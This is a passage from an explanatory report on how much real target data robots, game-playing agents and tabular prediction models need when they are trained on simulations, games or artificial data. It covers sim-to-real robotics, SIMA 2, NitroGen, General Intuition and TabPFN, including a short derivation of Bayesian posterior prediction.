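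This is about as close as robotics comes to transfer with zero target data. The engineers still supplied knowledge of the target by choosing the ranges and writing a reward with ten weighted terms that penalised wasted effort, hard landings and slipping feet. Such choices still matter. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a simulated ANYmal completed part of a trail in 81% of runs, at an average of nearly 4.7 metres per second. But the researchers had not tried to tune the rewards that shape its gait, and they don't expect the policy to work on a real robot in its current form. The simulated robot runs with one front leg locked and uses its knees aggressively to climb.

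Drone racing requires more precision than walking, and randomization was not enough for it. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The researchers trained a policy in simulation and flew it around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. They then measured how the drone's motion and its position estimates differed from the simulator's predictions. They added those errors to the simulator, rather than randomizing the drone's physics, and trained the policy further there.

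In simulated tests with realistic errors of this kind, a policy trained with randomization could not finish a single lap. Randomization makes a policy cautious, which is acceptable for a walking robot but not for a drone racing at its physical limits. Kaufmann and colleagues also used more real data than the 50 seconds, because they had fitted their model of the air's effect on the drone to earlier flights on the same track. The total was still very small compared with the week of practice that the human pilots had. The trade-off for using so little data was that Swift was specialised. It could not recover from a crash, and a change in the lighting could make it fail.

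### Handling objects

Most paid physical work involves picking things up, and for a long time transfer from simulation was weakest there. By 2026 several teams could train robots to handle objects without any real demonstration of the task. In *FetchMan* (2026), a humanoid robot walks up to objects in places it has never seen and grasps them. *Zero-HLM* (2026) also uses a humanoid that walks and handles objects, and compares simulated with real demonstrations. Two other projects used a fixed robot arm. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), the model also predicts what the camera will see next. *AffordSim* (2026) tests placing, pouring and hanging.

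| Project | Simulated demonstrations per task | Real demonstrations per task | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FetchMan* | not comparable (imitation, then reinforcement learning) | 0 | 73.3% |
| *Zero-HLM* | 800 | 0 | 66.7% |
| *Zero-HLM* | 100 | 0 | 43.3% |
| *Zero-HLM* | 0 | 100 | 46.7% |
| *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* | about 800 | 0 | 35% |
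| *AffordSim*, best policy | not stated | 0 | 25% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the projects, but the three rows from *Zero-HLM* can be compared because they use the same tasks and the same underlying model. Training on 100 simulated demonstrations worked nearly as well as training on 100 real ones, and training on 800 simulated demonstrations worked clearly better. Replacing 100 real demonstrations with 800 simulated ones is worthwhile because a computer produces the extra 700 without human labour. The simulated data could also cover starting positions, table locations and combinations of objects that the real demonstrations had left out. The comparison doesn't include a robot trained on 800 real demonstrations, so it can't show whether simulation would match real data collected on a large scale.

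"No real data" also needs a qualification, because some of these policies build on pretrained models. *Zero-HLM* started from GR00T N1.7, a pretrained robot model. The *FetchMan* policy processes images with DINOv3, a network that Meta pretrained on a vast collection of photographs. When a different pretrained image network replaced DINOv3, success in simulation fell from 67% to 42%, and the policy never completed the whole task on the real robot. In *AffordSim*, the two policies built on pretrained vision-language models scored 25% and 23%, while the three others scored 8%, 3% and 0%. These results therefore support the claim that a robot needs no real data beyond what was used in pretraining, but not the stricter claim that it needs no real data at all.

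A smaller design choice mattered about as much in *FetchMan*. The working policy outputs small changes to each joint's position. A version that output target positions instead, trained for the same number of steps, scored only 16.7% on the handling part of the task and again never completed the whole task. Because results depend so much on engineering decisions, a low score for one system is weak evidence about what simulation can do in general.

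### Why walking and flying transfer better

Contact is probably the main reason manipulation transfers less well than flight or walking. A drone in flight doesn't touch any objects, and a four-legged robot that slips can correct itself with the next step. A robot hanging a mug on a rack has to bring the handle and the hook together within a small tolerance, and if it drops the mug, the attempt is over. In *AffordSim*, the best success rates on hardware were 40% for placing a banana on a plate, 30% for pouring and 10% for hanging the mug. The tasks ranked in the same order in simulation, so the low scores partly reflect how hard the tasks are, and not only how much performance drops on hardware.

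Soft materials cause trouble for a related reason. Simulators model both mud and cables badly, but a walking robot can treat mud as a disturbance and push through it, while a robot that threads a cable has to control how the cable bends.

Handling objects also involves more variety than walking. A robot's body stays the same wherever it goes, so one set of motor recordings works for every hill it climbs, but every kitchen has different objects and lighting. A robot that handles unfamiliar objects has to see them, whereas the early walking robots needed no camera and Swift's policy received no images, only an estimate of the drone's position and the corners of the next gate.

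Generated scenes help with this last problem. Horizon Robotics' *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* describes robots that practise in three-dimensional scenes made by a generative model. A policy trained in a single scene did well there but badly in new scenes, and training in more scenes improved performance in new ones. Practising in 100 simulated scenes raised the success rate on a real robot from 21.7% to 75%.

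Language models have also begun to do some of the work of building simulations. In *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), a language model writes large numbers of test scenarios and a vision-language model judges whether the robot succeeded. The project released more than 10,000 hours of synthetic data on over 200 tasks, and its developers conclude that such data can replace real data "under controlled conditions". Setting up training in simulation by hand can be slow. For the 2019 ANYmal, a skilled person took about two days to tune the reward for walking and about a week to tune the reward for getting up safely after a fall.

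### Copying the target into the simulator

A developer can simulate the specific kitchen where the robot will work instead of trying to cover every possible kitchen. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) presents such a system from SceniX, a robotics company that joined World Labs in July. Its engineers capture the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, and build a simulation from them. They check the simulation by running the same movements in simulation and in reality and comparing the results. They then create thousands of variants with different lighting, clutter, physics and object positions, train a policy on them and put it on the real robot.

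World Labs reports that robots performed five tasks for an hour each without human help, including routing a power cord around a refrigerator, plugging in cables, moving test tubes and picking single pencils out of a pile. The cable tasks are notable because cables are soft, contact-heavy objects, the kind that simulators used to handle worst. But World Labs gives no success rates for these tasks, and an hour without intervention could include many failed grasps that the robot retried.

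World Labs describes the policies as trained with "zero real-world training data". The policies do practise only in simulation, but the scan and the demonstrations come from the target domain, so they are target data even if the policies never train on them directly. The method greatly reduces the amount of target data needed, because one capture yields thousands of variations, and World Labs expects the same simulation to serve later robots and policies too. The size of the saving depends on how long a capture takes and how many demonstrations it needs, and World Labs states neither. A business with 500 different tasks may still need 500 captures. Some AI developers take the same approach to office work, using models to build copies of software for agents to practise on.

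### Whether real data can be replaced

The roboticist Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, argues that surrogates such as simulations, videos of people and hand-held grippers cannot replace real robot data. He says training on a surrogate helps only with behaviour that works both in the surrogate and on the real robot, and only where the model can't tell the two apart. Models get better at telling them apart as they improve, so the range of useful behaviour shrinks. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but this also removes information it could have used. Levine accepts surrogate data as a supplement to real experience.

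*FetchMan* gives this argument some support. Its image network was frozen, so training in the simulator could not adapt it to the peculiarities of rendered images. That restriction may well be part of why the policy transferred, and Levine expects restrictions of this kind to hold back stronger models. But the predicted decline has not yet appeared in the results. Robots trained in simulation handle objects far better in 2026 than in 2019, using much more capable models.

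One reader replied to Levine that nobody doubts real-world data is best for training, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. A tennis player, for example, can build most of the necessary skill in drills before playing matches against strong opponents. This seems right, and it means the dispute is about how much real-world data simulation can save at high levels of performance. The *Zero-HLM* comparison covers success rates between 43% and 67%, so it is weak evidence about the 99% that a laundry or a warehouse would want, where the saving may be much smaller.

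Physical Intelligence relies on real-world data. It trained its general-purpose robot model π0 on a varied mixture of such data, which human operators collected partly by steering robots by remote control, according to TWIML AI's *π0* (2025). In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine gives 2030 as a median estimate for robots that run a household entirely on their own, and expects deployed robots to improve from their own experience. Robots would then produce target data while doing useful work, which would make the data much cheaper to collect. But as of 2026, most robot learning systems still relied mainly on human demonstrations, Levine observed in a conference talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*.

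By 2021, roboticists were also giving practical reasons to prefer real data. Someone has to add to a simulator the disorder that the physical world already has. A researcher can buy a Rubik's cube for a robot to practise with, but building a simulated cube that turns properly can take weeks. And since only a test on hardware can show whether a better simulator has helped, it may seem simpler to work on hardware from the start. Generated scenes and automated scanning have considerably weakened the first two reasons.

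Testing on hardware gets harder as robots get more general. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within 1.4 percentage points takes about 5,000 trials, while 100 trials give a margin of about 10 points. A robot meant for any kitchen needs such tests in many kitchens. World Labs therefore tests each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on a real robot, and finds that the simulated tests rank the versions correctly. NVIDIA's *SimFoundry*, another system that builds simulated scenes automatically, reports an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real success rates. Individual scores match less closely. One policy succeeded 28% of the time in the simulator and 16% on the real robot.

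## Agents trained on games, moved to new games and robots

Robots trained in simulation practise the task they will later do, in a simulator that resembles the real setting. Most games don't resemble any job, so practice in them helps with real work only if an agent learns something more general than the game. Early agents often learned little beyond the levels they had played.

In 2018 OpenAI measured this failure with CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of each level. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like and test an agent on ones it has never seen. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes nine agents. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth never saw the same level twice. Each agent played about 2 million rounds, so the one with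 100 levels played each level about 20,000 times.

Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even with 16,000. In RandomMazes, a simple maze game, a sizeable gap remained with 20,000 levels. Researchers call this overfitting, which means that an agent learns details of its training levels instead of learning to play. This was close to the easiest kind of transfer, because the new levels had the same rules, graphics and controls as the old ones.

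Variety in training helped, and the agent with unlimited levels did best on new ones. With only 500 training levels, adding randomness to the game helped more than standard remedies such as penalising large weights or altering the images, much as domain randomization helps robots. But more levels of CoinRun can't prepare an agent for a game with different rules. The agent has to work those out while it plays.

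### Learning unfamiliar rules within minutes

DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, to do this. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes how AdA learned in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that the agent sees in first person. Each task has a goal and a landscape with objects in it, and some tasks also have a second player or rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and leave a purple cube. A task can hide some or all of these rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. A program can generate more than 10^40 different tasks by combining goals, landscapes and rules.

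AdA plays each task several times in a row. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. In training, the memory clears after one to six attempts and a different task begins. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's weights over a very large number of tasks. Because the hidden rules change from task to task, the weights can't simply store the right moves. An agent scores better if it tries combinations of objects early, remembers what happened and uses that in later attempts, so training reinforces this behaviour. This form of meta-learning is called meta-reinforcement learning.

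This only works if the memory holds enough detail. AdA uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which can access stored records of earlier moments. An older type of network, which compresses the past into a single running summary, failed to adapt in XLand. When it could also access stored records, it achieved most of the transformer's performance.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from them, so Bauer and colleagues also automated the choice of tasks. In one method, a program decides whether AdA should train on a task by comparing its score with that of a dummy player that does nothing. AdA probably has little to learn from a task on which the dummy scores well. Another method keeps an archive of tasks on which AdA seems to fall furthest short of the score it could have achieved. Both methods worked far better than random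 selection, and the archive worked best, particularly when the agent had many attempts.

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that were not in its training set, and scored it relative to a version trained further on those tasks. AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks on its first attempt and on 72% by its thirteenth, with no change to its weights. The improvement was largest on hard tasks. The 20th-percentile score, which four-fifths of the tasks exceeded, rose from 0.04 to 0.61.

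Thirteen attempts take at most about nine minutes, while AdA's training episodes lasted at most four minutes. AdA kept learning for about twice as long as it had in training. This is mildly encouraging on Cotra's question of whether fast learning over long periods requires equally long training episodes, but it is only weak evidence about skills that take months to acquire.

Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 tasks they designed by hand. Both improved with more attempts, and AdA improved at least as fast as the people did. The researchers rescaled AdA's scores and the people's scores separately, each to its own range, to allow for systematic differences between them, so the comparison measures how quickly each improved, not which played better.

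AdA adapted better as the researchers increased three things:

- **Model size.** They varied the transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters. Larger models scored higher, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts, so size helped learning during play more than it helped first attempts.
- **Memory.** They varied how far back the agent could look from 600 steps to 4,200. Longer memories kept helping even when they were longer than all the attempts put together.
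- **Richness of tasks.** A larger pool of training tasks raised scores, and raised them more for a larger model. Complexity mattered too, since simple tasks limited how much a bigger model could gain.

A model with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. The larger model outperformed the other only when it learned partly from a smaller model for the first 4 billion steps of its training.

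All the tests took place inside XLand. A task counted as new if it combined a goal and rules in a way that the training tasks did not, but the controls, physics and general look of the world stayed the same. AdA could also learn from demonstrations, and human ones sometimes helped a great deal, but they could not overcome the limits of the tasks it had trained on. These results are good evidence that practice on varied tasks can teach an agent to learn quickly within one artificial world. Bauer and colleagues did not test whether this ability carries over to a commercial game or a robot.

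### Transferring a learning rule

AdA's weights hold both a way of learning and a great deal of knowledge about XLand. DeepMind has since tried to transfer a way of learning without any knowledge of the game. Every reinforcement learning program has an update rule, which determines how an agent's weights change in response to what its actions led to. Experts usually design these rules by hand. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had a computer find one:

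1. They replaced the usual formula with a neural network, the meta-network. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards, and determines how the agent should change. Its own weights start out random, so at first the rule is useless.
2. A large population of agents learns at the same time. Each agent plays in its own environment, and all of them use the same meta-network.
3. A program estimates how well the agents perform and calculates how to change the meta-network so that agents learn better.
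4. After many rounds, the researchers use the finished rule to train new agents in environments that played no part in the search.

Disco57, a reinforcement learning rule found by a search on 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games, averaged over the middle half of the results. According to davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, this beats earlier rules that people designed. The score isn't evidence of transfer, because the search used the same games. Disco57 also worked well in environments outside the search, which is better evidence. These included ProcGen, a set of games with generated levels, and NetHack, a dungeon game with very different inputs and actions. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules beat or roughly matched the best existing ones on several benchmarks. A second rule, Disco103, came from a search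 that also included ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional environments, and it was stronger still.

Oh and colleagues use "zero-shot" in yet another sense, to mean that they test the rule on new games without changing it. Each new agent still starts with no skill and has to practise the new game, as AlphaZero did.

A learning rule that works unchanged on new tasks would still save a lot of effort. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) note in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that moving a reinforcement learning algorithm from video games to robots usually takes a lot of expertise and computation, because someone has to retune its settings. A rule that learns faster would also reduce the practice each agent needs. Neither improvement helps much with work that an agent can't practise repeatedly, such as litigation.

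### What a language model adds

SIMA 2, another DeepMind agent, learned to play in seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research environments (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). It sees the screen and sends key presses and mouse movements, with no access to the game's internal data. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model. They trained it mostly on recordings of people playing, with instructions attached to the actions, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

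They also tested SIMA 2 on games it had not trained on, including ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft, where they used 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark. The previous agent, SIMA 1, had completed only two of these types, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types, though this count doesn't show how reliably it succeeded. In both games, its overall success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's.

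For comparison, SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never tried these two. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 of the ASKA tasks. SIMA Team concludes that the agent is approaching the level of a first-time player, but warns against reading much into the comparison because people failed mostly by running out of time and the agent mostly by exploring badly.

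The comparison also had to be limited to first attempts, because people understood how a game worked after two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has only a short memory, and the gains SIMA Team reports in ASKA came from further training. So SIMA 2 is closest to people in the first few minutes, before they have learned how the game works. AdA could improve within minutes, but only in XLand. None of these results shows a single agent that can both enter an unfamiliar commercial game and learn it as quickly as a person.

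Gemini could barely play the games without further training. In the ten training environments, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after SIMA Team had put considerable work into the prompts. This is evidence that pretraining, however much it covered games, was not enough, and that these models also needed practice at acting in them.

Training on gameplay alone was not enough either. SIMA 1, which had trained on gameplay without a pretrained language model, struggled to recognise a campfire in ASKA because it looked different from those it had seen. SIMA 2 recognised one in the distance and walked over to it. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it identified the red one. It could follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although its gameplay training was all in English. In The Gunk, another game it had not trained on,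 it used the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" to infer that it should hold down a mouse button. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of that game with a person giving it instructions.

SIMA 2 probably learned how to move and use controls from gameplay, and got its knowledge of what things are and what to do with them from Gemini. But the experiment doesn't isolate Gemini's contribution. SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning and an additional training game, and SIMA Team did not report how the untrained Gemini models did on ASKA or Minecraft.

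Gemini's training data may also have covered the test games. The internet has many Minecraft guides, and SIMA Team chose the game partly to see whether the agent could use what Gemini had learned about it in training. ASKA is the stricter test because it only became available in June 2024, but the agent could still draw on what Gemini had learned about survival games in general.

After training on games, the agent scored 8.4% lower on a coding benchmark, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions than the Gemini model it started from. SIMA Team calls these losses modest, and had mixed some of Gemini's original training data into the gameplay data to limit them. Because all three scores fell, the results don't support the idea that playing action games makes a model better at intellectual work. Language models trained on text games are a separate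 case.

### Practising in a new game without human demonstrations

Where SIMA 2 did badly in ASKA, SIMA Team let it practise. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100 using the video. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts.

At first, SIMA 2 reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks in a fixed set. After several rounds of practice, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game ASKA for several hours. The same model graded both the practice and the results, so part of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. This is less worrying because, in a separate test where a person told it what to do next, the improved agent got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

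This practice counts as target data, so the result supports the claim that an agent can manage with little human data from the target, but not with no target data at all. Attempts in a game are easy to collect, and here nobody had to demonstrate the tasks or write a scoring rule for each one. The same approach would suit any target that a developer can copy and run repeatedly, but not a physical setting such as a real kitchen.

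SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 in Genie 3, a DeepMind system that generates interactive photorealistic scenes. The agent could find its way to objects in these scenes despite having trained only in games and research environments. Practising in city scenes also improved its performance on most tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. These tasks mainly involved moving to a particular place. SIMA Team presents robotics as a future use and did not test the agent on a physical robot.

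### Gameplay without a language model

In *NitroGen* (2026), Magne, Awadalla and colleagues from NVIDIA and several universities trained a model with about 500 million parameters to imitate players in more than 1,000 games. It takes one frame of the game as input and outputs the next 16 controller actions. It has no language model and doesn't follow instructions.

Ordinary gameplay videos don't record which buttons the player pressed, but some players show a small picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of such videos to train NitroGen. They trained another network to read the buttons from the pictures, which it did correctly in 96% of frames. They discarded stretches in which the player did little, which left 40,000 hours, and covered up the controller so that NitroGen couldn't see which buttons were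 lit.

The NitroGen paper measures transfer by removing one game from the training data, training the model on the rest, and then training it further on a limited amount of data from the missing game. It compares the result with an identical network trained from scratch on the same data from that game, with the same amount of computation. The test covers two games, a dungeon game seen from above at an angle and a three-dimensional action role-playing game.

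| Game left out of training | Tasks | Improvement over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Dungeon game | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| Action role-playing game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Combat | 52% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Navigation | 25% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Tasks specific to the game | 5% |

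The improvements are relative, so a gain of 52% would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%. They also can't show by what factor the need for data fell, because both networks had the same amount. A gain of 25% might be equivalent to a hundred more hours of gameplay if success rises slowly with more data, but to only a few if it rises quickly.

The earlier training helped a lot with fighting and moving around, which work in similar ways across many action games, but very little with mechanics that only one game has. Even with 30 hours of a new game to learn from, thousands of hours of training on other games therefore left most of the new game's peculiarities still to be learned. The earlier training also helped more in the action role-playing game than in the dungeon game, probably because action role-playing games made up 35% of the training hours.

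NitroGen completed some tasks in a range of games without further training. It did about as well in games that generate a new level for each attempt as in games with fixed levels that it might have memorised. This is a clear improvement on the agents in CoinRun, which did poorly on new levels unless they had trained on a great many.

NitroGen cannot plan ahead. Giving it more than one past frame didn't improve its play, which Magne and colleagues attribute to the kind of games they chose. They also warn that it may do worse in strategy games, which need more planning and are usually played with a keyboard. Many office jobs are more like strategy games than combat games. The network's design comes from GR00T N1, an NVIDIA model for humanoid robots, but all the experiments were in games.

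### Eight minutes with a four-legged robot

General Intuition, a company in New York, has moved a model trained on games to a physical robot. Its sister company, Medal, runs a platform where players share clips of their games. According to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026), the clips record exactly which button a player pressed and when, so General Intuition doesn't have to recover the actions from pictures, as NitroGen's developers did. Takahashi (2026) reported in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models* that Medal is on track to receive 3 billion videos a year.

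General Intuition trains an action model, which chooses what to do next, and world models, which predict the result. Its best-known world model, MIRA, learned from 10,000 hours of bots playing Rocket League, a car-football game. MIRA generates a playable version of the game for four players at 20 frames per second. The company plans to have agents practise inside such models, where mistakes do no harm.

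i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* describes the action model controlling a large four-legged robot as it wandered around General Intuition's office, while an agent running on the same model played a game similar to Fortnite on a nearby screen. The company adapted the model to the robot using eight minutes of real robot data, collected on the street rather than in the office. Silicon Canals adds that the robot's only sensor was a front camera, and that people walked past and put new objects in its way. It sometimes bumped into a chair leg or a bin.

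The demonstration shows that a model trained mainly on gameplay can steer a robot around an indoor space it has no data from, usually without hitting things. That is more than SIMA 2 or NitroGen has shown. Several other claims are supported only by the company's own statements, including the eight-minute figure, the claim that everything else the model learned came from games, and the claim that it also works on drones.

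The reports contain almost no measurements. They don't say how often the robot hit something, how long it ran without help or how often it reached its intended destination. The robot's default behaviour was to explore, which has no definite goal and so no success rate. In an interview for GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, the chief executive, Pim de Witte, said that transfer to real robots had come much faster than expected, but gave no figures.

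The most important missing result is a measurement of how well the robot would do without training on games. A model trained from scratch, or first trained on ordinary photographs, might also learn to wander around an office from eight minutes of data. Until someone tests this, nobody can calculate how much data the game training saves. Magne and colleagues made this kind of comparison for NitroGen and found that earlier training on games gave a real but moderate benefit.

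Kumar and colleagues had already trained a robot to walk without real data, but they used a simulation of its own body. Medal's clips weren't made to resemble any robot, so if the result holds up, the same data could serve many machines. Robots trained in purpose-built simulators already walk reliably outdoors, so i-SCOOP seems too broad in saying that whether transfer from simulation to reality works at scale is an open question across the whole field. The description is fair for models trained on ordinary games.

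### Moving around and handling objects

De Witte says the transfer works because people play games and operate robots remotely in the same way, by looking at a picture and moving a controller. In PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation* (2026), de Witte says that training on such data produces a model that can act on its own in a broad range of environments, including real ones. i-SCOOP quotes an important condition, that the model works on anything a person can control with a game controller or a keyboard and mouse.

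This fits navigation very well. Steering a character through a building in a first-person game is almost the same problem as steering a robot through an office, because both require watching a moving camera view and turning before hitting walls or furniture. A person who steers a four-legged robot with a controller normally chooses only its direction and speed, and the robot's own software moves the legs. If the demonstration worked like this, the model didn't have to learn to walk and only had to learn from the eight minutes how this robot responds to commands.

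Handling objects is different because games leave out most of the difficulty. In many games, a player picks up an object by standing near it and pressing a button. SIMA 2 learned to pick up sticks in ASKA this way, but it didn't learn where the fingers should go, how hard to squeeze or what happens when a stick slips. Recording billions of button presses wouldn't supply this information. A robot hand also has many joints, which a person can't easily control with two thumbsticks.

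None of the published accounts of General Intuition's work describes a robot that handles objects. At Slush, a technology conference in Helsinki, co-founder Vincent Micheli said in November 2026 that AI for the physical world was still at an early stage. ETN, a Finnish electronics magazine, listed handling objects among the problems that remain hard for robots. Micheli expects thousands of different robots in the near future, each designed for a precisely defined task.

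Training on games may still help with parts of manual work. A warehouse robot has to reach the right shelf before it can pick anything up, and starting with a model that can already navigate could leave developers with only gripping to teach. But for most jobs in a warehouse or kitchen, gripping is the part that takes the most work to teach. General Intuition still wants data from real machines, and according to i-SCOOP, it favours early customers who can provide useful real-world data and many different kinds of robot.

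## Prediction models trained only on artificial data

Agents trained on games still needed data from a new game or robot to work well there. Some prediction models come closer to learning without target data, because they train only on data generated by a program. These models fill in a missing column of a table. For example, a hospital with records of past patients' ages, test results and readmissions may want to predict which of today's patients will return within a month.

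The usual method is to train a new model on each table. For about twenty years the strongest such models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together many small sets of yes-or-no rules. A prior-data fitted network trains only once, on millions of artificial tables. It takes a whole real table as input and predicts the missing answers by in-context learning, without changing its weights. Unlike GPT-3, it can do this without training on any human text.

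### Learning from invented tasks

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method. It starts with a prior, which here means a program that produces random prediction tasks. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a task, t, at random. A task is a rule that links inputs to answers, usually with some noise.
2. The program uses this rule to generate a dataset, and hides some of the answers. D stands for the rows with visible answers, x for the inputs of a hidden row and y for its answer.
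3. The network takes D and x, and gives each possible answer a probability, q(y | x, D).
4. The loss is −log q(y | x, D), which is small if the network gave the true answer a high probability. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

Over many invented datasets, this minimises the expected loss:

L = E[−log q(y | x, D)]

To see which predictions achieve the minimum, consider all the invented datasets that happen to have the same D and x. Their hidden answers still differ, because different tasks can produce the same visible rows. If p(y | x, D) is the share of these datasets in which the answer is y, the average loss over them is

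−Σ p(y | x, D) · log q(y | x, D) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) measures how unpredictable the answer is, and no network can reduce it. KL(p‖q) measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs p(y | x, D) for every D and x, and the rules of probability give this as

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) · p(t | D) dt

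This is the Bayesian posterior prediction, the average of the predictions under every possible task, weighted by how probable each task is given the visible rows. The integral is usually too hard to calculate, but the network can be trained without it, using only examples drawn from the prior, which take little compute to generate.

Suppose each task is a coin, and the program draws its bias (the probability of heads) uniformly between 0 and 1. The network receives the results of four tosses and predicts the fifth. With uniform biases, every number of heads from 0 to 4 is equally likely, so out of 30,000 invented coins about 6,000 show exactly three heads in four tosses. About 4,000 of those 6,000 land heads on the fifth toss. The network should therefore predict 4/6, not 3/4. The integral gives the same answer:

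∫ b · b³(1 − b) db / ∫ b³(1 − b) db = (1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6

A network that predicts 3/4 has an average loss of 0.654 on these coins, while one that predicts 4/6 has a loss of 0.637, so training pushes the prediction down to 4/6.

The best prediction depends on the prior. If all the invented coins had biases between 0.4 and 0.6, the best prediction after three heads in four tosses would be about 0.51. After 100 heads in a row it would still be only 0.59, because no coin in the prior lands heads more than 60% of the time, whereas the uniform prior would give 0.99. The derivation shows that the network's predictions are the best possible for the invented tasks, but real tables may be quite different from those tasks.

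The derivation also assumes a flexible enough network and enough training. Müller and colleagues checked this with Gaussian processes, a standard model of smooth curves with an exact formula for the Bayesian prediction. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and got closer with more training. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similarly close match on another statistical problem, in cases simple enough to calculate the exact answer.

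### From small tables to a million rows

The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. To create each training table, their program first generates a random network of causes and effects. It computes each quantity from its causes with a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds some noise. The program then picks some of the quantities as the table's columns and one as the answer to predict. It also adds common defects, such as missing values. Training TabPFN on about 100 million of these tables took two weeks on eight graphics cards.

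Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. The models had to predict a category in 29 datasets and a number in the other 28. For each dataset, the researchers gave the models 90% of the rows with answers, tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different splits. The table compares TabPFN with CatBoost, the strongest conventional method at its default settings. On each dataset, the best result counts as 1 and the worst as 0.

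| Answer to predict | Settings | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Default | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Category | Tuned for up to four hours | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Number | Default | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Number | Tuned for up to four hours | 0.968 | 0.875 |

This scale makes differences look large even where the methods are nearly equally accurate. But with its default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to predict categories and did better than every individual conventional method did after four hours of tuning.

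TabPFN saved much less target data than time. With half the rows, it did as well as CatBoost did with all the rows and default settings, a saving factor of about 2. The two methods differ in more than their training, so training may not explain the whole saving.

Later versions can handle much larger tables:

| Version | Year | Maximum rows | Maximum columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
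| TabPFN v2, the version in the tests above | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that further training on real datasets widened the model's lead over its rivals, so the artificial tables must have lacked something useful. Three months later, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) described *TabICLv2*, a network trained only on artificial data that beat this improved version without any tuning. They built a program that generates more varied datasets, but they also changed the network and the training method, so the better data may explain only part of the gain.

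By September 2026, models trained only on artificial data could match the best models. *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model that was trained only on such data and performs on par with the strongest rivals on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. On a second benchmark, it ranked first on tasks with more than ten categories, although none of its training tasks had more than ten. In the same month, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that the TabPFN model family ranked first on seven benchmarks, winning an average of 89% of comparisons with the best conventional model on each.

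### Where conventional methods still win

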